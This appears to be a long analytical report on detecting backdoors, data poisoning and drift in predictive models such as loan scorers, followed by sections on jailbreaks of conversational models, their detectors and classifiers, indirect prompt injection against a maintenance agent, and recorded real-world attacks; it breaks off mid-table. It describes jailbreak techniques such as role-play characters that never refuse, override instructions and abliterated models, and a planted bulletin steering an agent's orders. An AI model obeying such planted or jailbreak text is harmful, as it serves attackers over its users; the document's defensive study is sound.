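In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. To get an answer for a suspicious input without running the model on it, the buyer runs the model on random other inputs and works out the answer from the outputs.

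For example, the lender's formula adds ten points to the debt share for each late payment. If an applicant with seven late payments declares a debt share of 13.7%, she should score 83.7, but the backdoored model gives her 40. The lender picks two other points on a straight line through her application and has the model score them.

| Application | Debt share | Late payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
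| Random point | 32.6% | 4 | 72.6 |
| Random point | 20.0% | 6 | 80.0 |
| Applicant, by extrapolation | 13.7% | 7 | 83.7 |

The score rises by 7.4 over two late payments, or 3.7 for each, so one more brings it to 83.7 and the lender refuses the loan. One of the random points could hit the backdoor, so the lender repeats the calculation with other pairs and takes the median. Each point is drawn to look, taken alone, like a random ordinary application, so the attacker can't corrupt many of them without ruining the model's measured accuracy.

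Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier proposed averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. This works if the alterations are larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But according to the later paper, a malicious trainer can corrupt the model all around a chosen input, so that it gives the wrong answer for every copy. Querying the model at points far from the input avoids this problem.

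The main obstacle is that the buyer must know something about the true outcomes. In the linear version, the outcomes must lie close to a linear formula, and the cases must be spread evenly over their range. A loan either defaults or does not, so no linear formula closely matches loan outcomes. Extrapolation also magnifies errors. With 20 features, the basic guarantee requires the model's normal errors to be 400 times smaller than the error the buyer will accept. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have an improved version for linear outcomes with harmless noise, and methods for polynomials and some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the outcomes of medical scans have a structure this simple, and the researchers call their results preliminary evidence.

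### When to inspect the weights and when to control the supplier

Inspection works best against changes made after the owner approved the model. The owner can detect these by comparing the weights with a trusted copy, however well the attacker hid them. The same comparison would expose an altered copy of a public model if the original developer had published a hash. Inspection can also find crude backdoors, such as a visible signature circuit or a trigger confined to a small patch, but a clean result means only that the inspector found none of the signs he looked for.

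The theorems give a buyer good reason not to rely on inspection alone when the supplier trained the model. The buyer could ask for cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that this is not enough unless the buyer also supplies the random numbers or can verify that they are genuine. Such proofs suit a supplier that only rents out computing power, but are much harder to apply when the supplier also chooses the data and the design. Banks often hire suppliers to make those choices, and a bank that does so has to trust the supplier. Otherwise it has to train the model itself or use one simple enough to check in full.

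To defend against poisoned data, an organization needs to record where each training example came from and which version of the data produced each model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends authenticating sources, using version control, screening the data and testing for triggers. Suppose a lender learns that a data broker was compromised two years ago. If it knows which 5,000 records came from the broker, it can delete them all and refit the model without having to find the poisoned ones. The lender should do this even if the old model seems fine, because a backdoor acts only when its trigger is present. The old and new models would therefore probably give the same results on ordinary applications, and an accuracy test can miss the backdoor for the same reason.

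Such records show who supplied an example, but not why. When the ring repaid its small loans to move the cutoff, the loans, borrowers and outcomes in the lender's own files were all real. To stop the ring, the lender would have to notice that the borrowers were connected, or limit how far a few hundred new loans can move the cutoff.

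## Monitoring drift and outcomes after deployment

A lender may not discover a ring of borrowers until it has issued the loans and seen how they perform. Organisations usually monitor a deployed model to find out when it has gone out of date. They look for drift, a change over time in the model's inputs or in how those inputs relate to outcomes. A lender can compare this year's applications and their scores with those from when it built the model. Once the loans have had time to default, it can also compare actual defaults with predicted ones.

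Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024) includes worked examples on how well a model ranks borrowers, how accurate its predictions are and how stable the borrower population is. Similarly, the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US bank regulator's manual that dates from 2007, says examiners should expect a bank to compare a model's actual performance with its expected performance and to act when the model deteriorates.

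### Twenty false applications among 10,000 loans

Suppose a lender issues 10,000 loans a year, of which 3% normally default. This year, 20 borrowers got their loans by overstating their incomes, and 60% of those 20 will default.

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, describe the population stability index (PSI) as the most widely used measure of such changes in credit risk. The lender divides the range of scores into bins, often ten deciles that each contained a tenth of the loans when it built the model. If e is the expected share of loans in a bin and a is the actual share,

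PSI = sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

The index is zero if every share is as expected, and any difference raises it. Suppose the false applications add 20 loans to one decile and, since the total is still 10,000, another decile has 20 fewer.

| Decile | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| With 20 extra loans | 10% | 10.2% | 0.00004 |
| With 20 fewer loans | 10% | 9.8% | 0.00004 |
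| Each of the other eight | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| All ten | 100% | 100% | 0.00008 |

The usual warning levels come from a 1994 book by Lewis, who named the index. In his example, the bank should investigate a value between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if the value is higher. The false applications produce a value less than a thousandth of the lower level. About 650 loans would have to move from one decile to the other for the index to reach 0.10.

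Setting a lower warning level would hardly help. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of loans approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of bins. With ten bins and 10,000 loans, chance alone produces an average index of 0.0009, eleven times the effect of the false applications. An alarm at 0.0017 would go off in 5% of normal years and in about 7% of years with 20 false applications.

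In small portfolios, the customary levels cause false alarms instead. Potgieter and colleagues simulated portfolios of 50 loans in ten equal bins, and the index reached 0.25 in 24% of them although the population had not changed. They propose a test that accounts for portfolio size and allows a stated tolerance, such as one percentage point in any bin. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites a similar argument that, with large samples, what matters in practice is whether a change is big enough to harm the scorecard's predictions.

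Tolerating small shifts is sensible for deciding when to rebuild a model, but it makes the drift test less useful against a small attack. The 20 false applications shift two bins by 0.2 percentage points each, well within a tolerance of one point.

### Comparing two samples of cases

A two-sample test measures how easily chance could explain the difference between two groups of cases, such as last year's loans and this year's. One version calculates how far apart the groups are. It then mixes the cases together, repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups, and counts how often the random groups are at least as far apart as the real ones.

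The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is one way to measure how far apart two groups of scores are. It compares the share of cases below each possible score in the two groups and uses the largest gap. With 10,000 loans in each year, chance produces a gap above 1.9 percentage points about one time in twenty. The 20 false applications change the gap by at most 0.2 points.

Other tests compare whole applications, checking whether two from the same year tend to be more alike than two from different years. These tests can reveal a change that no single field shows. For example, stated incomes and stated jobs might each have the same distribution as last year, while high incomes now appear more often beside low-paid jobs. With only 20 such applications among 10,000, though, the difference would probably be too small to detect.

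### Waiting for the defaults

Outcomes provide stronger evidence than scores because the false applicants default 20 times as often as other borrowers. The lender expects 300 defaults among its 10,000 loans, with a standard deviation of about 17 if the loans are independent. The 20 false applicants produce 12 defaults on average, compared with 0.6 for 20 ordinary borrowers, so they add about 11 defaults, or two thirds of a standard deviation. An alarm that goes off in 5% of normal years would detect this increase only about 17% of the time.

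The lender could also compare actual with expected defaults in each score decile. False applicants who exaggerate just enough to get approved end up in the riskiest decile of approved loans. If 8% of the loans there normally default, the excess is about 10 defaults, which is still unremarkable because the standard deviation is nearly 9. If the same borrowers had exaggerated enough to reach the safest decile, where perhaps five loans in 1,000 default, 12 extra defaults would be easy to notice.

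FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, rank people by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent within 24 months, according to the FDIC. A lender that checks its model against the same outcome has to wait two years for complete results, and may issue another 20,000 loans in the meantime.

### When outcome labels arrive, and which never do

The wait for an outcome label differs between sectors, as does the chance of ever getting one.

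| Sector | Outcome label | When it arrives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Default or repayment | Months to years after the loan | Outcomes of refused applicants |
| Network security | An analyst's finding | After an investigation, or when damage appears | Nearly all traffic that raised no alert |
| Medical imaging | Biopsy result or later diagnosis | Often within weeks of a suspicious scan, possibly years after a cleared one | Most cleared patients, who have no biopsy |
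| Maintenance | Failure, or wear found during a repair | When the machine fails or a mechanic opens it | Failure dates of parts replaced early |

When a model's decision affects whether anyone learns the outcome, only some cases get labels. The accuracy a lender or hospital measures therefore leaves out refused applicants and most scans the model cleared.

Whether outcome data reveal an attack depends on the error the attacker wants. A fraudster who gets a loan eventually repays or defaults, which gives the lender a label for his case, though the lender may not learn why he defaulted. If a saboteur poisons the model so that it refuses good customers, they get no loans, and the lender can't see that they would have repaid. Hiding a tumour or malicious traffic from a model also prevents the biopsy or investigation that would have supplied the label.

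The lender can get some of the missing labels by approving a small random share of the applicants its model refuses. If 20% of them default, 100 such loans would produce about 17 more defaults than 100 ordinary ones. The FDIC's examiners also look for reports on overrides, which are staff decisions to grant or refuse a loan against the score. Overrides provide outcomes for some applicants below the cutoff, but staff presumably chose those applicants because they looked better than their scores, so their outcomes may be a poor guide to how the rest would have repaid.

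In network security, Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating the Latent Manifold* that manual labelling is impractical at the scale of real traffic, so their system looks for drift without labels. It groups the features that a detector's inner layers produce and checks for an unusual share of outliers. If it finds drift, it starts an update of the detector.

### Why a drift alarm cannot identify an attack

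A drift alarm shows that the data have changed but not who or what changed them. In a blog post for the credit bureau Experian, Kari Michel (2009) lists ordinary reasons a lender's applicants change, including new marketing, different products or prices, competition and the economy. If an advertising campaign moved 700 loans from one decile to another, the index would rise to about 0.12 and set off the customary warning. The lender would investigate, find the campaign and probably be satisfied. If the 20 false applications arrived in the same year, the alarm would not reveal them.

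In joint guidance with American agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) suggests that gradual changes more likely indicate drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones more likely indicate an attack. This rule of thumb may help with crude attacks, but it has exceptions in both directions. The guidance lists a data feed's switch from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, though that change happens overnight. Attackers can also poison a model gradually through its retraining. The false loan applications cause no visible trend or jump.

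Ordinary change and attacks are even harder to separate in network traffic, because each can cause the other. In *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe this drift as permanent and partly adversarial, since attackers change their methods when security teams start to track them. They also point out that a change can make a model's decision boundary wrong without altering the distribution of its inputs. In lending, for example, a recession can make people more likely to default even if their applications are unchanged. An input monitor would not raise an alert, and the lender would learn of the problem from the defaults.

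Michel, Khan and colleagues prefer to choose stable features before training. Their measure of stability combines the change from one period to the next with the total change since the start, so a feature that moves slowly but steadily in one direction does not count as stable. A drift monitor could make both comparisons to detect the same kind of gradual change.

Zha and colleagues exclude drift caused by attackers from their threat model, although they acknowledge that an attacker may imitate harmless changes in traffic. Acharya and Zhang (2026) report in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* that attackers can also design evasions to produce weaker drift signals.

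### Grouping loans by source

The extra defaults are much easier to see if the lender knows where the false applications came from. Suppose all 20 came through one broker who arranged 100 of the year's loans. The lender would expect three defaults among those 100, with a standard deviation of 1.7, but would see about 14. The same excess of 11 would then be more than six standard deviations.

That figure makes the result look rarer than it is, because counts this small don't follow a normal distribution. An honest broker with 100 average loans a year would have 14 or more defaults in about two years out of a million. Even if the lender works with 100 such brokers, chance is a poor explanation.

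The lender could therefore investigate any broker with at least ten defaults. With 100 honest brokers, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in eleven years, and it would catch the dishonest broker about 97% of the time. The lender could act sooner by counting only defaults in the first six months. If a quarter of all defaults happen by then, a threshold of five defaults has a similar false-alarm rate but catches the dishonest broker only 29% of the time. Borrowers who never meant to repay would probably default earlier than this assumes, which would raise the chance of catching the broker.

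Real brokers differ more than this calculation assumes. An honest broker who serves people with insecure jobs may have twice the average default rate. The lender should therefore compare each broker's defaults with the number the model predicted for that broker's customers, and look more closely at brokers whose defaults regularly exceed the prediction.

Grouping works only if the lender picks a grouping that matches the attack. If the ring spreads its 20 applications over 20 brokers, each broker has about half a default more than expected, which nobody would notice. The applications might still share an employer's phone number, a device or a bank account. But each extra grouping creates more groups that can look suspicious by chance, so the lender has to raise its alarm limits or accept more false alarms.

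### Random audits

The lender could verify the incomes of a random sample of borrowers soon after approval, before most of the loans' outcomes are known. Such an audit doesn't need a suspicion or a default to trigger it.

If the lender checks the incomes on 500 of the 10,000 loans, it has a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20 false applications. For a 95% chance, it would have to check about 1,400. If it checks 500 and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that there are no more than about 60 false applications among the 10,000. This is reassuring about the portfolio as a whole, but a ring of 20 could still have gone undetected.

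A lender learns more from a single discovery by following it up. Suppose 2% of all borrowers exaggerate their incomes on their own. A random audit of 500 loans would then find about ten of them, and one member of the ring would not stand out. But if the lender checked the other loans from each exaggerator's broker, it would find about two false incomes per 100 loans at a typical broker and more than 20 per 100 at the dishonest one.

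The auditor should contact the employer directly, because a broker who supplied a false application could also have supplied a false payslip. The lender also has to select loans for audit randomly and secretly. If brokers know that the lender audits only loans above $20,000, a dishonest one can stay below that amount.

Random audits can also provide labels for cases that a model's decisions would otherwise leave unlabelled. Reviewers can check a sample of the scans a radiology model cleared, the traffic that raised no alert, or the machines classified as healthy. Such audits are least useful where attacks are extremely rare. In Axelsson's example, 20 events in a million are attacks, so an analyst would have to inspect about 50,000 random events to find one.

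### Re-examining stored applications

Once the lender suspects a group of loans, it can work out what went wrong if it has kept each application exactly as the model received it, along with the score and the model version. It can then obtain verified figures for the loans that defaulted, rescore those loans, and compare the new scores with the original ones.

| Test on the suspect loans | Ordinary change | False applications | Poisoned model |
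|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the application with verified figures | Mostly agree | Disagree | Mostly agree |
| Run the current model on the verified figures | Still approves | Often refuses | Still approves |
| Run the model from before the suspected poisoning on the original application | Usually approves | Usually approves | Often refuses |

In a recession, borrowers may have told the truth and lost their jobs afterwards, so rescoring their applications with verified figures changes few decisions. If they overstated their incomes, the model refuses many of the applications when it rescores them with the verified figures. If the applications are accurate but an older version of the model would have refused them, retraining changed the decisions. Poisoning could be the cause, but ordinary retraining changes some decisions too, so the lender would have to find out which new training records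 made the difference and where they came from.

These tests can also give mixed results, since a fraud ring may start during a recession and verified figures from two years ago may be hard to get. They are still more informative than the drift alarm because they use facts that the model never received.

### Replacing an intrusion detector after an alarm

Many organisations respond to a drift alarm by retraining the model. Retraining an intrusion detector replaces the model that must catch all later attacks. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) used three public collections of network traffic to test when the replacement is better than the old detector. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of normal traffic not flagged.

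The size of the drift barely predicted how much replacing the detector would later help. At 250 alarms in simulated streams, the correlation between the two was between −0.01 and 0.05, depending on the dataset. The old detector's recent accuracy was a much better predictor, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.70. The less accurate it had been, the more a replacement helped. However, measuring recent accuracy requires labels, while computing the drift score does not.

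The researchers also tried testing both detectors on 32 labelled flows before each replacement and keeping the old one if it did better. This check helped when the new detector had less training data, with 512 examples of each class compared with 2,000 for the old one. On traffic that had not changed, such replacements lowered balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points on average. When both detectors had 2,000 examples, the loss essentially disappeared and the check had no detectable average benefit.

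In 13 replays of traffic in its original order, replacing the detector after every alarm never did worse overall than keeping the old one throughout. In one replay, the old detector's balanced accuracy was 52%, close to guessing. Replacing it after every alarm added 35 points, but checking each replacement first reduced the gain to 28, because the check sometimes rejected or delayed a useful update. In another replay, where the old detector was still at 83%, the check raised the gain from 8.4 points to 9.9. Checking each replacement therefore seems most worthwhile while the old detector still works reasonably well, or when the new one has had little data.

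If one flow in 100 is an attack, an analyst has to inspect about 100 flows to find one attack to label. In a simulation, starting with flows that had raised an alert reduced this work by a factor of five to eight. But Fernández-Barrios and colleagues drew the 32 flows for the check separately and at random, because a sample chosen from alerts would over-represent the attacks that the old detector already catches. When only 1% of flows were attacks, most of these samples contained none, and the check no longer protected against bad replacements.

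The experiments assume that nobody has tampered with the training data, the alarms or the labelled flows, and the researchers do not claim that their check defends against poisoning. A replacement model with a backdoor would probably pass the check, just as it would pass an ordinary accuracy test.

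## How jailbreaks of conversational models compare

Jailbreaks of conversational models are probably easier to notice than attacks on predictive models, because a jailbreak produces text that anyone who sees it can read immediately. A lender, by contrast, may wait two years to find out whether its model was right about a borrower.

### How a jailbreak works and what it leaves behind

A conversational model writes its answer piece by piece, based on the prompt and what it has written so far. Its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon, but cannot train it on every way of asking. A jailbreak puts a forbidden request in a form that the model answers. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) mentions hypothetical scenarios, instructions that claim to override the developer's, and conversations that lead up to the request step by step.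 Some attackers instead use a program to find a string of characters that makes the model comply.

Adversarial examples for images often rely on changes too small to see. Kadali and Papalexakis point out that attacks on language models mostly work through the meaning and context of the text. The attacker therefore doesn't have to hide anything from a human reader, and usually no human is reading the text.

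A successful jailbreak leaves a readable prompt and answer. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can log the conversation.

| | Attack on a predictive model | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone judge the output without later facts? | Rarely for a loan or a repair date, more often for a scan | Often, though it may take an expert to tell whether instructions would work |
| Who sees the output? | The organisation that relies on it | The attacker, and the provider if it checks |
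| Who has a reason to report it? | Anyone the error harms, if they learn of it | Nobody in the conversation |
| How many attempts does it take? | Often hundreds with black-box access, one with white-box access | One if a known prompt still works, otherwise hard to predict |
| What can a log contain? | Inputs, scores and model versions | The whole conversation on a hosted service, nothing if the attacker runs the model himself |

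A user who jailbreaks a conversational model wanted the forbidden answer, so he has no more reason to complain than a borrower who got a loan by overstating her income. If the borrower defaults, the lender bears the loss and so notices it, but the provider of a conversational model may never learn what the user did with the answer.

Some jailbreaks become known because people share them. Kadali and Papalexakis note that public repositories and online forums contain a growing number of jailbreak prompts. Developers can collect these prompts and test their models on them, but other users can copy them too. A user who copies a prompt that still works needs only one attempt, so the log contains no series of failed attempts before it.

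Attackers can also prepare a jailbreak on a model other than the target, as they can prepare an altered scan on a substitute. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, cite work from 2023 in which text computed on openly available models jailbroke the largest proprietary ones. Some of the developers soon blocked these attacks, but outsiders could not tell whether the models had become more robust or the developers had just added a filter.

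### Can the provider recognise a forbidden answer?

The best argument that jailbreaks are easier to observe is that the output itself contains the forbidden material, such as instructions for making a poison, and software can look for it. Schwinn and colleagues point out that early image classifiers returned only a class, which left a detector nothing to examine in the output. The word "healthy", for example, looks the same whether the model is right or wrong.

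An attacker who jailbreaks a conversational model cannot easily avoid getting an unusual answer. A loan applicant wants an approval, which looks like any other approval, but someone who wants instructions for making a poison needs an answer that contains them, and such answers are rare in ordinary conversations. He can ask the model to disguise the instructions, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. The disguised answer may pass a filter that checks only the answer, but a filter that also checks the prompt may identify what the words stand for.

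This argument assumes that the provider checks the conversation. Conversations are private, and a provider may have promised customers to delete them or not to let staff read them. It can still run software on each exchange as it happens, but when it learns of a new jailbreak, it cannot go back through old conversations the way a security team can go back through stored traffic.

If the developer has published a model's weights, users can run it on their own computers, and the developer receives neither the prompt nor the answer. Users can also remove the model's refusals. Kadali and Papalexakis describe "abliterated" models, whose safety training has been removed or disabled. Such a model may answer a forbidden request without any jailbreak.

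The claim holds for a hosted service that screens its answers, but a developer of open-weight models may know less about how people misuse them than a lender knows about the false applications it receives.

### What counts as a successful jailbreak

Noticing a jailbreak also requires deciding what counts as one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is much harder than defining a misclassification. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change to the image is small by some agreed measure and the resulting class is wrong, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the answer is "harmful", which has no formal definition.

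Jailbreaks also have no agreed limit on the attacker's input. In attacks on image classifiers, researchers allow only small changes to the original picture, because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack. Jailbreaks can use any input, because a developer wants the model to withhold a forbidden answer whatever the prompt. This leads to odd cases, such as a user pasting in a harmful text and asking the model to repeat it. The output is harmful even though the user has learned nothing.

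Early studies searched answers for certain phrases. Most now ask a second language model to judge whether the answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this:

- Many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless.
- An attacker may be able to fool the judge as well.
- A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because it blocks exactly the answers that the judge would have counted.

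People are not always reliable judges either. Someone without the relevant training may be unable to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Schwinn and colleagues add that judgments of harm vary with culture and personal values, and that some answers are hard to classify, such as one that agrees to help and then gives wrong information.

A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on how harm is defined. In a small check reported in *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) read 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. If that proportion held generally and the judge missed no answers that met the stricter standard, a reported success rate of 40% would mean that 3% of attempts produced something a person could use.

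The provider of a conversational model has the model's response to a jailbreak immediately, whereas a lender has to wait for a default. But the provider may still be unable to tell whether the response did any harm.

### Looking for jailbreaks inside the model

A jailbreak detector can examine the model's internal features while the model processes the prompt, instead of judging the answer. Some detectors of adversarial examples do the same with scans. Kadali and Papalexakis found that the features of jailbreak prompts differed from those of harmless ones in all eight models they studied, often from the early layers onward.

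They then used the difference to block jailbreaks in an abliterated version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A small classifier used each layer's features to estimate how likely a prompt was to be a jailbreak, and the program skipped any layer whose estimate exceeded 70%. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and spoiled the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention parts of the layers, which combine information from different words, blocked 61 jailbreaks and spoiled the answers to 8 harmless prompts.

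These rates count gibberish answers as blocked. Kadali and Papalexakis do not report how many of the 100 jailbreaks would have failed without the intervention. Most of the 22 that succeeded told the model, repeatedly throughout the prompt, to play a character who never refuses. The test did not include jailbreaks optimised by a program.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how such detectors would perform in use. They ran four detectors, all of which examine a model's internal features or gradients, against twelve families of published jailbreaks on four open-weight models. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's features at each layer with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half harmless and half malicious. It flags prompts whose pattern of similarities is unusual for a harmless prompt.

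Each detector's cutoff was first set on a curated collection of harmless instructions, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. On prompts from real users, MTK's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%. Real users write in more varied ways, and some of MTK's stored examples came from the same curated collection, so MTK rated the curated prompts as especially normal.

The researchers then reset the cutoffs using real users' prompts. The table shows the results, with detection rates averaged over the twelve families.

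| Model | MTK: area under the curve | MTK: false alarms with the curated cutoff | MTK: detection at a 5% target | MTK: detection at a 1% target | Best of the four detectors at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 23.6% | 57.0% | 12.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 11.6% | 74.2% | 17.4% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 27.2% | 60.8% | 16.0% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 25.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% | 36.9% |

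At a rate of one false alarm per 100 harmless prompts, each of the four detectors would therefore miss more than half of these jailbreaks. If jailbreaks were rare, most alarms would also be false, as in intrusion detection.

Detection rates differ widely between jailbreak families, which the averages don't show. One family combines a fixed template with a computed string of characters. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of these prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, but all of them at 7.6%, because most of their scores were just below the stricter cutoff. On Llama-3, it caught 0.2% of them at the target false-alarm rate of 5%, although the area under the curve for this family was 0.918.

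Tehabsim and colleagues tried to fix this by replacing 200 of MTK's malicious examples with prompts from this family. On Llama-3, detection of the family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the family from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. A provider that updates its examples after each new jailbreak would have to retest the detector on all the old ones.

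A much simpler check looks for stretches of text to which a language model assigns low probability. At the 1% target, it caught every prompt in this family on three of the four models, since computed strings look like gibberish. Its average catch rate across all twelve families was only 9% to 17%, because most jailbreaks are fluent prose.

The attackers in this study submitted published prompts and did not try to evade the detectors. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks by adapting their methods to each one, with success rates above 90% for most. A determined attacker would therefore probably be detected less often than the table shows.

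### Screening whole exchanges

The strongest results come from systems that check the model's answer as well as the prompt. Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that uses one classifier for the prompt and another that checks the answer while the model is still writing it. The developers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. According to the announcement, a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different forbidden requests, but it also refused too many harmless requests. An updated version increased refusals by 0.38%.

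*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that evaluates each answer together with the conversation around it, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. Classifiers that use little computing power screen all the traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. The system also uses simple classifiers that read the model's internal features. It needs one fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that reads every exchange.

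On real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so its false-alarm rate could not be much higher than that. The detectors in Tehabsim's study missed most jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is far higher.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to make the system answer eight forbidden questions. No attack got answers to all eight in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence against universal jailbreaks, but it does not show what share of attacks the system detected. An attack that got seven detailed answers would count as unsuccessful, though the provider would want to know about each of the seven.

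### Attacks on maintenance agents

Some systems combine a predictive model with a language model. In the maintenance system that Arunkumar and colleagues studied, a predictive model estimates an engine's remaining life from its sensor readings. A language model acting as a maintenance agent then looks up the procedure in a collection of manuals and issues a work order. An attacker can alter the sensor readings or plant instructions in one of the manuals. Planting instructions in a document the model will read is called indirect prompt injection. Unlike a jailbreak, it harms the people using the model, so they have reason to report it if they notice.

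ConfGuard, the researchers' defence, makes two checks. The first is that a worn engine's predicted remaining life should not rise, and should fall by at most one operating cycle for each cycle the engine runs. ConfGuard compares each new prediction with recent ones for the same engine, and a human planner takes over if the new prediction breaks either limit by more than a set tolerance.

The second check compares the agent's decision with a fixed rule. Suppose the prediction is 70 cycles, with an error range of 42 to 98. The rule calls for immediate maintenance only if the upper end is below 25 and for no action only if the lower end is above 60, so here it requires an inspection. A planted service bulletin persuades the agent to order an immediate replacement. The agent still reports the 70 cycles correctly, so checking that number would not reveal the attack. ConfGuard rejects the order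 because it breaks the rule, and gives the agent one chance to correct it.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested this on NASA's simulated engines, with 300 cases for each attack. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. In the middle column, the agent had only a prompt containing the rule and a warning about attacks.

| Attack | Defensive prompt only | ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text that changes the urgency of the work | 29% | 0% |
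| Planted text that changes another field, such as the part number | 18% | 16% |
| Altered sensor readings | 54% | 12% |
| Altered readings and a planted text that explains them away | 67% | 12% |

The 0% follows from the design, because the researchers count the first attack as successful only if the urgency departs from the rule, and ConfGuard rejects every order whose urgency does. As they point out, the test shows only that the program applies the rule correctly.

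The second check also makes altered sensor readings more dangerous when it is the only defense. In that setup, 88% of the sensor attacks succeeded, compared with 54% for the defensive prompt. The false readings made healthy engines look close to failure, so the rule required immediate maintenance. In about a third of cases, the agent had cautiously chosen an inspection instead, and ConfGuard made it follow the rule.

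The first check is weak against gradual attacks. An attacker who recalculated the false readings at every step, and kept each change within the tolerance, could trigger needless maintenance in 63.8% of the cases where the engine was healthy. ConfGuard stopped none of these attacks before the first harmful order. Each prediction it accepted became part of the history for the next comparison, so the attacker could gradually shift the standard. Comparing each prediction with the one at the last inspection instead, with an inspection every 25 cycles, reduced the figure to 48.0%. Both figures assume more precise control than a real attacker would probably have.

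The results on simulated engines may also overstate how well the system works. In those tests, an attacker with a single attempt could never make a failing engine look healthy without triggering the first check. On data from a real compressor unit in the Porto metro, the attacker could do the equivalent in 18.3% of the cases close to failure, though the data contained only two failures.

An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working can set off the first check on purpose. Doing so sent 96.1% of cases to human planners. The planners would soon notice the attack, because ConfGuard normally sends them only 2.7% of all cases, or 8% in the test with the agent, which used cases from later in the engines' lives. They would still be left without a working agent.

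The planted texts that change other fields are harder to notice, because a wrong part number in a work order looks like any other part number to the planner reading it. Arunkumar and colleagues stopped these attacks by adding a program that traces where each entry came from and calls in a human if a part number, technician or appointment comes from a planted text. The system then passed 24% of those cases to a human. Without ConfGuard, the program did nothing against altered sensor readings, because a false reading arrives from the same source as a true one.

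## What recorded incidents show

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. Most were laboratory experiments on models the researchers had trained themselves, and a few were demonstrations on commercial products. Few criminal attacks on predictive models are on public record. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes the best-known cases.

### Attacks by criminals

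In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks it ran for several US states' unemployment offices. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed photos and videos of someone else. The figure includes only attempts that the company noticed.

One man who got past ID.me's identity checks became known when federal prosecutors charged him in 2022. They said he had used wigs and fake driver's licences to pass the checks, as part of a US$2.5 million unemployment fraud. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing ID.me Identity Verification*, a copy of a case record from the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, seems to describe the same scheme. It lists at least 180 false claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021, and payments of at least $3.4 million. The face recognition model may not have made any mistakes. If a fake licence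 showed the man in a wig and he wore the same wig for the check, the faces did match, and the Licence check failed.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for attacks in data from a cybersecurity company's phishing detector, which examines images of web pages and passes uncertain cases to analysts. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the team identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain pages. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used an optimisation program. The share of about 2% is not a reliable attack rate because, according to the team's slides, there were 9,000 uncertain pages in July 2022 and the team looked closely at only a small subset.

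Attackers have also tried to poison models that keep learning after release. Around 2016, they sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that it would let later malicious emails through. In another case, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify it. The VirusTotal case became public through ATLAS, which the non-profit MITRE maintains. Vassilev and colleagues don't explain how anyone discovered the Gmail campaign.

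### Demonstrations on commercial products

The demonstrations are easier to trace, because the people who carried them out published them.

| Target | Attacker | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance's malware detector | Researchers at Skylight | Added the same string of characters to malicious files |
| Proofpoint's email protection | Researchers | Trained a substitute model and used it to plan an attack on the real system |
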